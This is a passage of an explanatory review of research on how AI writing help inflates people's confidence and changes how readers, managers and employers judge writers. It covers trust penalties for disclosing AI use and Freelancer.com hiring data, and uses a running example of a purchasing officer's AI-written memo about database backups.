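| Prerecorded AI answers | 310 | 44% | 3% |
| Confidence ratings added | 812 | 17% | 1% |
| No confidence ratings | 843 | 32% | 2% |
| AI answers shown automatically | 853 | 35% | 1% |

Only the third experiment measured confidence. Without AI, people who had no money at stake answered 28% of questions correctly and rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 on average, so their confidence closely matched their accuracy. With AI, they answered 10% correctly but rated their confidence at 75.9, about 66 points too high.

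People who declined to answer presumably rated their confidence low, which would lower the average without AI. But even if all of them had rated it at zero, the average for the people who did answer would have been only about 36.

In the last three experiments, some participants earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one. These payments made them ask the AI less often when they had the choice, and those with access to it got more answers right. Yet in the third experiment, paid participants with AI still declined only 2% of questions and got 17% right. At those rates, they lost about six cents per question on average, though declining would have cost them nothing.

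Some reports misreported these results. Accuracy fell to one-third of its former level, from 27.5% to 9.2%, when Marcoccia and colleagues combined the experiments without money at stake, but beSpacific's *How AI makes people confidently wrong* repeats a claim that it "drops by one-third". The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* gives the right figures but takes them from different experiments. The fall from 44% to 3% in people's willingness to say "I don't know" comes from an experiment that didn't measure confidence.

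The fall in accuracy also depends on the choice of questions and model. Marcoccia and colleagues tried three more advanced models, including GPT-5.5, and found them often right on all but the hardest question. Access to one of these models might well have raised participants' accuracy. It is unknown whether people would stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent if the advice were usually correct.

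Other experiments have found that AI makes people more confident. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and randomly varied whether the AI's answers were right. According to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*, participants accepted 80% of the wrong answers, and those with AI reported 11.7% more confidence than those without. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* reports that incentives raised the rejection rate for wrong answers from 20% to 42%. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found that input from a language model made people more accurate but more than doubled their overconfidence.

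AI doesn't always have this effect. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos, and an AI that gave wrong answers greatly reduced their accuracy. Their confidence was virtually the same with and without AI, and depended more on whether they had watched the relevant part of the video. The results may differ because AI adds the most confidence when people have little to begin with, as with the colour of a uniform in a film they barely remember. The purchasing officer also started with little confidence about databases.

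### Borrowed confidence and bluffing

Someone who bluffs sounds surer than they are. The purchasing officer would be bluffing if he suspected that the backups might matter but wrote "no added risk" to win the argument about costs. But he asked a question he couldn't answer, got a clear reply with reasons, and may have sincerely believed it. In that case he was as confident as the memo sounded, although his confidence came from the model's answer and not from any knowledge of his own.

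The film experiment suggests that people can be sincere in this way. Participants typed their ratings into an online form and had nobody to impress. With a tiny amount of money at stake, people who had AI still rated their confidence at 73.5 and answered nearly every question, even though the money gave anyone who privately doubted the AI's answers a reason to decline to answer.

People may adopt an AI's level of certainty along with its answer. Sun reports that participants in the fact-checking experiment were more confident in their own decisions when the AI gave a high certainty figure than when it gave a low one, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

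Believing an answer because a model gave it is different from believing that you understand the subject. An officer who only trusts the model could tell the manager, "I don't know databases, but the AI was definite about this," and the manager would know whose claim to check. An officer who has also mistaken the model's knowledge for his own would leave out that caveat and might go on to answer further questions about databases. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things. The confidence question in their own study doesn't separate trust in the AI from a feeling of understanding.

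People can overestimate their performance even when AI improves it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes two studies in which people solved logic problems like those in the American law school entrance test. In the first, participants who used a language model scored about three points above a normal baseline but overestimated their scores by about four points. An employee whose reports have improved with AI could therefore still overrate them.

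A manager would need to respond differently to an employee who believes an AI model's confident answer than to one who is bluffing. Penalties for false claims might deter a bluffer, who knows what he is hiding, but would have less effect on someone who sees no risk. Asking "Are you sure?" wouldn't help much either, because the employee who believes the answer would sincerely say yes. Asking how he knows would work better, because an honest employee would say the claim came from the model.

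## Experiments on how readers judge a writer who used AI

The backup memo's effect on the purchasing officer's reputation likely depends on whether the manager knows that AI wrote it. In experiments, AI makes people sound more confident and better educated to readers who don't suspect its use, but readers who learn that a writer used AI tend to think less of that writer.

### Readers who don't know about the AI

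For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,939 UK adults write short political opinions with and without AI. In the main study, 1,501 participants each responded to three statements, such as one in favour of compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. They rated how far they agreed, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. A 2025 version of Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph based on the rating, the bullet points or the writer's paragraph.

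The writers could edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they edited only 23% of these paragraphs, most of them lightly. They preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63% of cases. They had already written their own, so they weren't just choosing the AI paragraph to save effort. About half the time, they explained that the AI paragraph expressed their opinion better.

Another 10,017 people then rated the paragraphs and their writers on 29 attributes. The instructions didn't mention AI. The researchers compared ratings of two paragraphs by the same person on the same statement, so differences between people who use AI and people who don't can't explain the results. The researchers left out cases where the writer preferred their own paragraph, since few people would send a version they liked less.

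| What readers rated (0–100) | Change with AI |
|---|---|
| How informative the text was | +23.4 |
| How optimistic the writer seemed | +9.6 |
| How clear the text was | +9.5 |
| How confident the writer seemed | +7.8 |
| How extreme the writer's opinion seemed | +4.5 |
| How open the writer seemed to changing their mind | −0.8 |

AI also made the odds that a writer seemed better educated 5.3 times as high, and the odds that a writer seemed to have a higher income 4.4 times as high. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. If half of readers would place someone above a certain level of education after reading that person's own paragraph, the odds are 1. Raising the odds to 5.3 would mean that about 84% of readers would do so after reading the AI version.

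Readers credited the writers with the model's content as well as its style. When a writer gave the model only a number for how far they agreed, the model had to supply every reason. Readers rated 20 attributes from 0 to 100, and their ratings changed by an average of 10.5 points when the model got only that number and 10.2 when it got bullet points. The average change was 6.0 points when the model improved the writer's own paragraph and 4.8 when it rewrote the paragraph. The purchasing officer gave his model some invoices and a request for savings, but no view of his own about standby servers, so his case is closest to those with the largest changes.

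People whose own writing sounded unsure gained the most from AI. A writer at the 10th percentile for apparent confidence gained 18.3 points, while one at the 90th percentile gained 2.6. Part of this gap could be chance. Only about ten people rated each paragraph, so some paragraphs could have scored low because they happened to get strict readers. A second version of those paragraphs would probably score higher with or without AI. But confidence ratings also varied less among the AI paragraphs than among the human ones, which can't be due to some paragraphs happening to get stricter readers.

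Readers' impressions also matched the writers' own answers to the same questions less closely when AI had helped. That fits the theory that readers can learn less about a writer from polished prose once anyone can produce it. However, the writers reported things like how confident they were, and nobody tested what they knew. The study therefore shows that AI makes people seem better informed than their own writing would, but it doesn't show how much readers overrate their expertise.

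### Effects on trust and persuasion

To see whether these impressions change what people do, Röttger and colleagues gave 802 new readers 20 pence for each of four paragraphs. Readers could keep the money or give some to the paragraph's writer. They believed the writer would receive three times what they gave and could return part of it, so giving more meant trusting the writer more. On average, readers gave 1.56p more, or about 8% of the 20 pence, to writers who had used AI.

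Another 7,996 people rated their agreement with a statement before and after reading a paragraph about it. AI-assisted paragraphs moved their opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than human-written ones. Both effects are small for a single text, but they could add up when a manager reads dozens of memos from the same colleague.

In the pairs of paragraphs where AI had changed readers' impressions most, the AI version earned 2.49p more trust and was 2.87 points more persuasive. Where AI had changed impressions least, it earned 0.58p more trust and was no more persuasive. Röttger and colleagues infer that the changed impressions cause the extra trust and persuasion. But they didn't assign the size of the change at random, and AI changed impressions most for people whose own writing was weak. The AI paragraphs may have done well in those pairs partly because the human ones were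 poor. On either explanation, the purchasing officer had a lot to gain, since he would have struggled to write two pages about databases himself.

### Attempts to make AI exaggerate less

Writers rated how far they accepted each of these changes on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 80.8 for AI making their writing clearer and 35.0 for AI making their political opinions seem more extreme. Röttger and colleagues tried to reduce the second effect.

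The researchers first tried warning the writers. Some of 669 new participants saw a notice about how AI tends to change people's writing, and had to acknowledge it before editing and again before choosing a paragraph. Some versions warned specifically that AI makes opinions seem more extreme. None of the warnings reliably changed how often people edited the AI text or preferred it.

The next experiment, with 769 other writers, added an instruction telling the model not to distort the writer's position. AI had made opinions seem 7.4 points more extreme without the instruction, compared with 6.2 points with it. That difference is small enough to be chance.

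A method called *reranking* worked better. The researchers used the ratings from the main study to train two reward models. One predicted how extreme a finished paragraph would seem to readers. The other used a writer's bullet points to predict how extreme that person's own paragraph would seem. The AI then wrote ten versions, and the system chose the one whose predicted rating was closest to the writer's, penalizing versions more heavily if they seemed too extreme. This cut the exaggeration by 54.6%, from 7.4 points to 3.4.

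But writers liked the reranked paragraphs less. They preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 48.8% of cases with reranking and 58.9% without it. Reranking also removed about a quarter of the gain in apparent confidence and clarity, and a sixth of the gain in apparent knowledge. Readers tend to see people with extreme opinions as clearer and more confident, so a system that makes writers seem less extreme also makes them seem less clear and confident. Röttger and colleagues point out that this gives developers little reason to sell a more faithful writing tool.

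An employer might have a reason to buy one. A similar system could try to match a writer's confidence, so that the purchasing officer's memo sounded about as unsure as his own notes on databases would have. But it would need notes to work from, and he had none. He might also prefer a tool that made him sound better.

### From political opinions to a memo

All of these texts were political opinions rather than work documents. Most adults can form an opinion on vaccination without special training, and readers can't check whether the opinion is correct. By contrast, the claim about the backups is either right or wrong, and the person making it may not know about databases.

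The readers also knew the writers only from a paragraph, whereas the manager already knows the purchasing officer. AI probably makes office writing look clearer and more informative too, but the exact figures shouldn't be applied to it.

### Supervisors who learn that a worker used AI

In a 2026 paper in *The Leadership Quarterly*, Samuel Meyers, Yochanan Bigman and colleagues studied the opposite situation, in which supervisors knew about the AI but saw none of the writing. *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job* (Dolan, 2026) reports that they first asked people to write a social media post in any way they liked and say how many minutes it took. Detection software then classified each post as the worker's own, AI-generated or copied from another person.

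In the first study, 392 managers learned only the classification. They could either rely on the time the worker reported or pay to check it. A manager earned $1.50 for relying on an honest report, nothing for relying on an exaggerated one, and $1.00 for checking. Managers relied on the report with an estimated probability of 68% if the worker had written the post, 24% if AI had written it, and 11% if the worker had copied it.

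Some reports describe the first two figures as the chance of earning a supervisor's trust, but the loss of trust may have been smaller than they suggest. A manager who only wanted to earn as much as possible should rely on a report when

probability that it is honest × $1.50 > $1.00

or when that probability is above two-thirds. Suppose managers thought that 70% of people who wrote their own posts reported their time honestly, and 60% of people who used AI. That is a modest difference, but it would be enough to make them rely on every report of the first kind and check every report of the second.

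Managers may also have doubted these reports because AI can write a post in under a minute, which leaves more room to exaggerate the time spent. A manager could therefore check the report without thinking the worker was less trustworthy in general. However, AI users also scored lower on standard survey measures of trust, and the penalty remained after the researchers accounted for how competent and professional the worker seemed. So managers probably doubted more than the reported time.

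The penalty persisted when supervisors used AI themselves, and it didn't depend on how important the task was. It stopped being statistically significant only when the organisation explicitly encouraged AI. Hayadan (2026), an Israeli science news site, reports that permitting AI wasn't enough. Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, states that the penalty applied even where employers encouraged AI, which contradicts both fuller accounts. However, a small penalty could have remained without being statistically significant.

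Hayadan also reports that one of the six studies took place outside the laboratory, among academic advisers who assessed real work by their graduate students. The advisers had more than a dollar at stake and knew the people they were judging. But the students chose whether to use AI, so this study is weaker evidence about causes.

### AI compared with other help

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) compared help from AI with other kinds of help in four experiments with 4,439 people, because any help might suggest that a person couldn't do the work alone. Reif told PsyPost that she became interested after employees said they hesitated to use AI because of how it would look, not because of its output.

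In *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, an earlier poster about the research, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024) report that people expected to seem less competent, less diligent and lazier if they got help from AI than if they got it from another source. Their worries seem to have been justified, because evaluators did judge AI users that way compared with both people who had other help and people who had none. The other sources of help included colleagues and ordinary software, according to the Fuqua School of Business's *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*.

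In a hiring task with money at stake, participants who didn't use AI themselves hired AI users less often. In the study by Meyers and colleagues, supervisors penalised AI use whether or not they used AI themselves. But they were deciding whether to check a report of working time rather than whom to hire, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) showed reviewers identical computer code and varied only how the engineer had supposedly produced it, so a lower rating could not be a fair response to worse work. Reviewers rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average when they believed AI had helped. The penalty was larger for women and older workers.

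People who volunteer that they used AI are also trusted less. This was true in all 13 experiments that Schilke and Reimann ran, with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Any trust people gained by being honest was too small to make up for the loss.

*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026) attributes the loss to doubts about whether AI is a legitimate way to do the work. This would explain why encouragement from the employer helped in the study by Meyers and colleagues, because supervisors then know that the worker did nothing improper. Schilke and Reimann similarly suggested in The Conversation (2025) that a workplace where people see AI as normal and accepted could reduce the penalty.

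### Discounting the text or marking down the person

Readers who learn that a writer used AI could give the text less weight without holding the AI use against the writer. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, using messages that would normally make the sender look kind or unkind. If readers only give the text less weight, an AI label should make someone who apologizes seem less kind and someone who accuses seem less unkind.

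In their first study, 119 people imagined planning a neighbourhood event with a friend called John. The event went badly, and John sent a message that either apologised or blamed the participant. Half of the messages carried the label "parts of this message were written with the help of AI". Participants rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to communicate like this, and then how likely a cold person would be. The researchers combined the two ratings:

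evidence of warmth = rating for a warm person / (rating for a warm person + rating for a cold person)

A score of 0.5 means the message is no evidence of whether John is warm or cold. Ratings of 8 and 2 give 0.8, which is fairly strong evidence that he is warm, while ratings of 6 and 4 give only 0.6. The label moved the scores for both kinds of message towards 0.5. In a second study, the label lowered ratings of the sender's warmth after thanks and apologies, but not after boasts and blame.

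If expertise works the same way, a label on the backup memo would stop the good vocabulary from counting in the purchasing officer's favour and make a clumsy memo count less against him. That would be sensible, because a writer deserves no credit for polish that came from a machine. The theory of costly signals also predicts that informed readers will discount polished writing.

But supervisors distrusted even AI users whose posts they never saw. They had no text to discount, so they must have treated the use of AI itself as evidence about the worker. The engineers' reviewers also marked people down although their code was just as good as before. Experts can face this penalty too. If the database administrator had asked a language model to shorten her reply, the manager might have thought less of her knowledge of databases, even though the model had contributed none of it.

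Even readers who think less of a writer may not check the claim. Khadpe and colleagues cite research in which people found arguments equally persuasive whether they were labeled as coming from AI or from a person, even though they trusted the AI source less. So a manager who learned that the purchasing officer had used AI could decide the officer is lazy and still cancel the backups.

### How much AI, and for what

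Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, studied whether the amount of AI use affects how readers judge a writer. They asked 261 people in Japan to read texts such as a thank-you letter, a guide to new equipment and a report on a new policy, and to rate the writer of each. The researchers then told them what percentage of the text AI had written or edited, from 0% to 100%, highlighted those sentences and asked for new ratings.

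Ratings fell further as the percentage rose. Perceived competence fell about half as steeply as trustworthiness. Readers who said they knew more about AI were more tolerant, and some thought better of the author. Trust fell most for letters and emails to friends.

Readers' comments suggest why. The most common complaint, in 144 comments, was that the author now seemed less credible or expert, and it came up mostly for factual and analytical texts. One reader considered AI very effective for specialised information, but found the author hard to trust because it wasn't clear whether the author had checked that information. Another 103 comments were about a lack of effort. But 183 comments described the AI as an acceptable assistant, and about two-thirds of these concerned texts with a stated AI share below 50%.

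Participants rated each author twice within a few minutes, with only the disclosure in between. They could probably tell that the researchers expected them to change their ratings, which may have exaggerated the effect. Readers who learn about a colleague's AI use weeks later, or who already suspected it, might react less strongly.

A study of workplace email found a similar pattern. Cardon and Coman surveyed 1,100 full-time professionals in the US about supervisors who use AI, according to the trade news site HR Dive. ScienceBlog reports that participants evaluated congratulatory emails written with varying amounts of AI help. Of those who judged messages with little AI help, 83% considered the supervisor sincere, compared with 40–52% of those who judged messages with a lot of it. In the first group, 95% considered the message professional, compared with 69–73% in the second, according to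 the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*.

PsyPost reports that some participants also questioned the supervisor's competence because they expected a manager to be able to write a simple email. They judged supervisors' use of AI more harshly than their own. But USC Marshall quotes Cardon as describing "almost no penalty" when employees think a manager used AI for a bit of editing.

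Employees are especially likely to object to AI-written congratulations, because they value congratulations partly for the effort. HR Dive reports that participants did, however, accept AI for routine information such as meeting reminders. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes research in which people criticised AI use much less for technical tasks, such as writing code, than for social ones.

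The backup memo is technical, so the manager might not mind that the purchasing officer used AI to lay it out. But it also recommends a decision, and the manager needs to know whose judgement the recommendation reflects. Nakano's participants seem to have distinguished between using AI for presentation and using it for judgement. One participant, after learning that AI had apparently supplied most of the reasoning, advised authors to use it only to make their writing clearer.

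### Recognising AI text and accusing the wrong person

Readers often have to guess whether a colleague used AI, and they don't seem to be good at it. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which readers generally struggled to tell AI text from human text when neither was labeled. Nakano and colleagues cite studies in which even people who knew about language models struggled to do this.

The University of Florida's summary of the email study, however, states that employees can often detect AI-generated content, but gives no detection rate. PsyPost describes participants as disappointed on "learning" that AI had largely written a message, which suggests someone told them. If so, the study measured how people react to AI text, not whether they recognise it.

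The experiment by Nakano and colleagues shows how easily a label can mislead readers. GPT-4o wrote every text, with minor corrections by a person, so nearly all the percentages of AI text that participants saw were false. One reader, told that a report contained no AI text, rated its author as highly intelligent, capable and sincere. Another, told that AI had written 40% of a text, complained about many unnatural expressions. In all, 132 comments mentioned awkward or mechanical style. The writing may have been awkward, but the same model also wrote the sentences that were not highlighted.

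Even a reader with some skill would wrongly suspect many people of using AI. Suppose a manager receives 200 memos, 50 of them written by AI. The manager recognises 60% of the AI memos and wrongly suspects 30% of the others, which is a discrimination score of 0.65. The manager then suspects 30 people who used AI and 45 who didn't, so 60% of the suspicions are wrong. The manager also misses the other 20 AI users. A detector that caught 90% of the AI memos and wrongly flagged 2% of the others would flag 45 people who used AI and 3 who didn't, so about 6% of its flags would be wrong.

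Those three people could still be distrusted as much as the real AI users, because the supervisors in the study by Meyers and colleagues knew only how the software had classified a post. People who naturally write clear, confident and cheerful prose may be at particular risk, since AI text also reads that way.

A false accusation can also distract from what the accused person wrote. If the manager suspected that AI had written the administrator's long reply about the backups, the conversation might turn to how she wrote it. She could prove her point about deleted tables with an hour's test, but she would find it much harder to prove that she had written the reply herself.

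### Why writers have a reason to keep quiet

Writers who use AI secretly can gain standing from the better text, but admitting it tends to lower their standing. However, in an article that PsyPost republished, Schilke and Reimann report that trust falls further when someone else exposes a person's AI use than when the person discloses it.

Whether it pays to hide AI use therefore depends on the chance of exposure, *q*. Let *b* be the standing that a writer gains if nobody finds out, *d* the standing lost by disclosing and *e* the standing lost through exposure. Hiding is better for the writer's reputation than disclosing if

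(1 − *q*) × *b* − *q* × *e* > −*d*

which means that

*q* < (*b* + *d*) / (*b* + *e*)

If *b* is 1, *d* is 2 and *e* is 4, the loss from exposure is twice the loss from disclosure, but hiding AI use is still better unless the chance of exposure is above 60%. These numbers are invented because the experiments measured gains and losses on scales that can't be compared.

The writer could also write without AI, which leaves their reputation unchanged. With the same numbers, hiding AI use is better for reputation than not using it only if the chance of exposure is below 20%. At 40%, someone who cared only about reputation would write the memo unaided, while someone who needed the time AI saves would use it and say nothing. Openly using AI is the worst choice for reputation at either level of risk.

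An employer can change this by reducing the penalty for disclosure. If explicit encouragement reduced *d* to zero, hiding would beat disclosing only when the chance of exposure was below 20%. Some incentive to hide would remain, because the writer would still gain when readers believed the text was unaided. Employees would also have to believe that the encouragement was sincere. USC Marshall's *Why Are Employees Reluctant To Disclose AI Use to Their Bosses?* describes a study of how mistrust of the organisation discourages employees from being open about AI.

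When many people hide their AI use, it is also harder for managers to learn how much AI improves their colleagues' writing. People who write unaided could try saying so, and some of Nakano's participants thought more highly of an author after reading that AI had written 0% of the text. But an AI user can falsely claim the same thing, as the researchers did for text written by GPT-4o.

A disclosure that AI helped, or that it wrote 40% of a text, also leaves out whether anyone qualified checked it. The experiments by Nakano and by Khadpe varied only whether AI contributed or how much, so they can't show whether the purchasing officer would lose more or less standing if he added that he hadn't asked the database administrator.

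## Evidence from hiring and freelance work on whether writing still shows ability

Employers often judge strangers by what they write, so hiring is a good place to test whether writing still shows ability. An employer who picks the wrong applicant pays for poor work, so employers have more reason to read carefully than people answering an online quiz. Researchers can also compare an employer's judgement with the applicant's experience or later results, which they can rarely do for the author of an office memo.

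### Pitches from people inside and outside their field

In 2023, Cowgill and colleagues recruited 343 people online to write pitches. Some had worked in either data science or management consulting, and pitched themselves for a job in each. Others were entrepreneurs with experience in either retail or education, and pitched a new business in each. Each person wrote as an expert in one field and a novice in the other. They wrote each pitch unaided and could then use ChatGPT to improve it.

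Another 801 people, who had hired or invested in these fields, made 6,440 evaluations. They rated each pitch from 1 to 5, estimated the probability that its writer had experience in the field, and stated how much they would pay for further evidence, such as a background check. They knew which pitches had AI help, so the experiment tests how much informed readers can learn from a pitch, not whether AI deceives people who don't suspect it.

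Cowgill and colleagues report that AI raised screening errors by 4–9%. The lower figure is the rise in evaluators' uncertainty. The higher one is the rise in their squared errors on a logarithmic scale, which gives a lot of weight to estimates that were almost exactly right. Those became rarer with AI. On an ordinary scale, the average squared error rose by only about 1%, which could easily be chance. The published counts show how the estimates changed:

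| Evaluator's estimate | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Leaned the right way | 43.6% | 41.3% |
| Undecided (40–60%) | 20.3% | 21.9% |
| Leaned the wrong way | 36.1% | 36.8% |

AI mainly made evaluators less sure. It hardly changed how often they leaned the wrong way.

The evaluators weren't good at this task even without AI. Across all the pitches, the counts give a discrimination score of about 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Their average squared error was 0.31, and answering "50%" every time would have lowered it to 0.25. A single pitch contained little evidence of expertise for AI to remove. However, "expert" only meant someone with experience in the field, and larger differences in ability might be easier to see.

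Evaluators offered an average of $39.37 for further evidence when a pitch had AI help and $37.27 when it didn't. The increase was 6–9%, depending on how it was calculated. In a follow-up survey about hiring, interviews were the most popular alternative to written pitches.

AI made it easier to recognise experts from countries where English isn't the main language, such as Poland and Mexico. On the logarithmic scale, errors fell by about 16% for these writers and rose by about 19% for writers from English-speaking countries. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that someone who has spent a career in education knows the field's English terms and can use them to direct ChatGPT even if their general English is weak, which a novice with weak English can't do. If the database administrator were writing in her second language, AI might make her knowledge easier for the manager to see. The evidence is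 mixed, though, because evaluators' uncertainty didn't clearly differ between the two groups of writers.

The AI-assisted pitches were also second drafts, so some of their improvement could have come from the extra round of work. And the evaluators had less at stake than real employers. They earned about $12 an hour and didn't have to work with anyone they chose.

### Recruiters who didn't know which letters had AI help

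In an experiment reported in *Labor market signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, 2026), 137 students at two Dutch universities each wrote a cover letter to one of four multinational companies in the spring of 2024. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT. Two recruiters from the company, who had not been told about the AI, then graded each application and rated how likely they were to invite the applicant to an interview.

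Access to ChatGPT raised the letters' grades by about 0.22 standard deviations, and the weakest letters gained most. But it had no detectable effect on the likelihood of an interview. Abbas Nejad and colleagues' explanation is that ChatGPT improved the opening and closing paragraphs, while recruiters' interest in an interview depended mainly on how clear the letter was and how well it explained the applicant's motivation. ChatGPT cut language errors by 37% but introduced longer words, which made the letters harder to read. With only 137 applicants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on interviews.

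In a second experiment, 401 recruiters judged some of the same letters. Some knew which letters had AI help, while others knew only that some letters did. Recruiters who knew that the best unaided letters were written without AI rated them more highly and were more likely to invite their writers to an interview. On their own, recruiters couldn't identify AI help better than chance.

### What a tailored proposal was worth on Freelancer.com

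*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies real hiring decisions on Freelancer.com, where employers post short online jobs and workers apply with a price and a brief written proposal. The data cover 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024.

To measure how well each proposal fitted its job, Galdin and Silbert had a language model answer nine questions about it, with a score of 0, 1 or 2 for each. Five questions were about tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the details of the job and understood its goal. The other four were about general quality, such as clear English and evidence of relevant experience. Tailoring counted double, but a proposal got no points for it if the worker had copied almost all of the text from another application. They then converted the total to a scale from 0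 to 18:

score = (18 / 28) × (2 × tailoring points + general points)

On a small sample, the model's scores differed from a human reader's by no more than two human readers' scores differed from each other.

Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation stronger improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as asking for about $26 less, after accounting for other information employers could see, such as the worker's reputation on the site. Each extra point on the proposal scale helped as much as asking for about $9 less.

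Employers had good reason to value tailored proposals. Workers who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored proposals, and those who got the job were more likely to complete it with a five-star rating. Each extra point for tailoring went with a rise of about 1.7 percentage points in the chance of a five-star completion. Workers spent an average of only a minute and a half reading the job post and writing the proposal. A proposal can evidently be informative even when it takes very little effort, but so little effort is also easy for AI to remove.

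By spring and summer 2024, a proposal one standard deviation stronger was worth about $15, or about $3 per point. Stronger proposals no longer predicted five-star completion. The time a worker spent on the proposal still predicted it, but employers couldn't see that time. Proposals written with the website's AI tool averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for proposals from before ChatGPT. Among these AI-written proposals, the ones that took longer tended to score lower.

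Employers therefore still valued tailored proposals after tailoring had stopped predicting good work. Some may not have adjusted yet, or may have liked tailored proposals for other reasons. The later data include only 1,659 jobs, completed or not, for this comparison, but that is enough to rule out a link as strong as the earlier one.

This was a comparison over time, and other things changed too. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, more of them came from newcomers, and AI changed coding itself. Still, the timing suggests that AI writing mattered. A proposal three points stronger used to raise a worker's chance of getting the job by 30–40%. That advantage began to shrink after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and fell to about 10% after the website introduced its AI tool in April 2023.

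The proposals' scores varied more in 2024 than before ChatGPT, whereas the pitches that Cowgill and colleagues collected became more similar with AI. Readers learned less from the text in both cases, and the screening model allows for either pattern.

### A simulation of hiring without useful proposals

Galdin and Silbert estimate that if proposals became useless as evidence of ability, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures come from a simulation, not from observed changes in hiring on the website.

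The simulation uses data from before ChatGPT. Galdin and Silbert couldn't observe workers' ability directly, so they inferred it from the prices workers asked and the effort they put into proposals, assuming that more able workers find this effort easier. They then simulated the same market with no proposals. Employers could see only each worker's price and public details, such as reputation and country, and workers could change their prices in response.

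Able workers lost jobs partly because employers could no longer recognise them. They also struggled to compete on price because they tended to need higher pay to make a job worthwhile. Hiring fell most, by 24%, among workers in both the most able fifth and the fifth with the highest costs. The average winning price fell by 5%, which roughly made up for the poorer work, so employers were slightly better off overall. Workers were 4% worse off.

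Real employers may do better than this because they still gave proposals some weight in 2024 and could also have used interviews or tests, which the simulation leaves out. But they may do worse if AI also makes other evidence, such as work samples, less reliable, which the simulation doesn't account for either. The 19% figure is best read as an estimate of how much employers relied on proposals before ChatGPT.

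### What employers used instead

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined how employers on the same website responded to its AI tool, which could write a proposal in one click. Only workers on certain paid plans had the tool, and employers couldn't see who used it. The study covered 5.8 million applications for about 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing, from January to September 2023.

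Cui and colleagues measured tailoring on a scale from 0 to 1 by how many words a proposal shared with the job post, giving unusual words more weight. For one job, which involved a horizontally scrolling section of a website, two AI-written proposals scored 0.54 and 0.35. A sloppy human-written proposal that offered "Vertical Scrolling" scored 0.34, and a polite, generic letter scored 0.001. The measure therefore shows whether a worker used the job's vocabulary, but not whether they understood the job.

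Access to the tool led workers to tailor their proposals more, especially if their earlier proposals had been generic. It may also have helped them get callbacks, meaning private conversations that employers on this website start with applicants. The estimated gain was 5%. Cui and colleagues consider this only suggestive because it depends on the assumption that workers with and without the tool would otherwise have followed similar trends.

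Tailoring became less useful to everyone. Before the website introduced its tool, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored was about half a percentage point more likely to get a callback. Afterwards, that advantage fell by 52%, to about a quarter of a point. The link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the tool was introduced, so the tool may not explain all of these changes.

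Employers also gave less weight to tailoring in proposals written without the tool. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 70% for proposals written with the tool and by 36% for the others. Some of the others may have been written with ChatGPT, but employers couldn't reliably tell which, so people who wrote without AI probably lost some of the credit for their effort.

The link fell by 51% among employers who had hired on the website before the tool arrived, compared with 28.5% among those who hadn't. Cui and colleagues suggest that experienced employers knew what applications used to look like and noticed the change more easily. Inexperienced employers also adjusted, perhaps because they had heard about AI or received an unusual number of polished proposals at once.

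As employers gave tailoring less weight, they turned to workers' past jobs and reviews. The link between a worker's reputation score and callbacks grew by 22%, but the link with offers didn't clearly change. Galdin and Silbert found a larger shift in their later data. A reputation one standard deviation better was worth about $28 to employers before ChatGPT and $46 in 2024. The two studies use the same website and overlapping periods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had studied separate markets.

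Cui and colleagues found no change in pay or in the share of jobs that employers filled or workers completed. Work histories may have replaced much of the information that proposals lost. But these measures could stay the same even if less able workers did more of the jobs, since workers can complete a job badly. The data also end five months after the tool's introduction.

Past work is harder to fake than a proposal, but newcomers don't have any to show. Wright, one of Cowgill's co-authors, also worries that evaluators without reliable evidence may fall back on biases about gender, race or where someone studied, according to Columbia Business School. The school suggests interviews and background checks as alternatives to written material. Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* also suggests live tests and short trial contracts, in which a worker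 does perhaps the first tenth of a job before the employer commits to the rest. None of these studies tested how well such methods work.

Workers submitted over 75% of the tool's proposals within a minute of requesting them, but there is some evidence that spending longer on editing helps workers get hired. Cui and colleagues compared applications by the same worker and found that about three extra minutes of editing was associated with an increase of 0.29 percentage points in the chance of an offer, when the average chance was 0.44%. However, workers may have spent more time on jobs that already suited them, so the editing may not have caused the difference.

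### Colleagues with a track record

More than 99.9% of the applications that Galdin and Silbert studied came from workers who had never worked for the employer they were applying to. A manager usually knows a colleague's record, so they should learn less from any one memo and lose less when AI makes memos uninformative.

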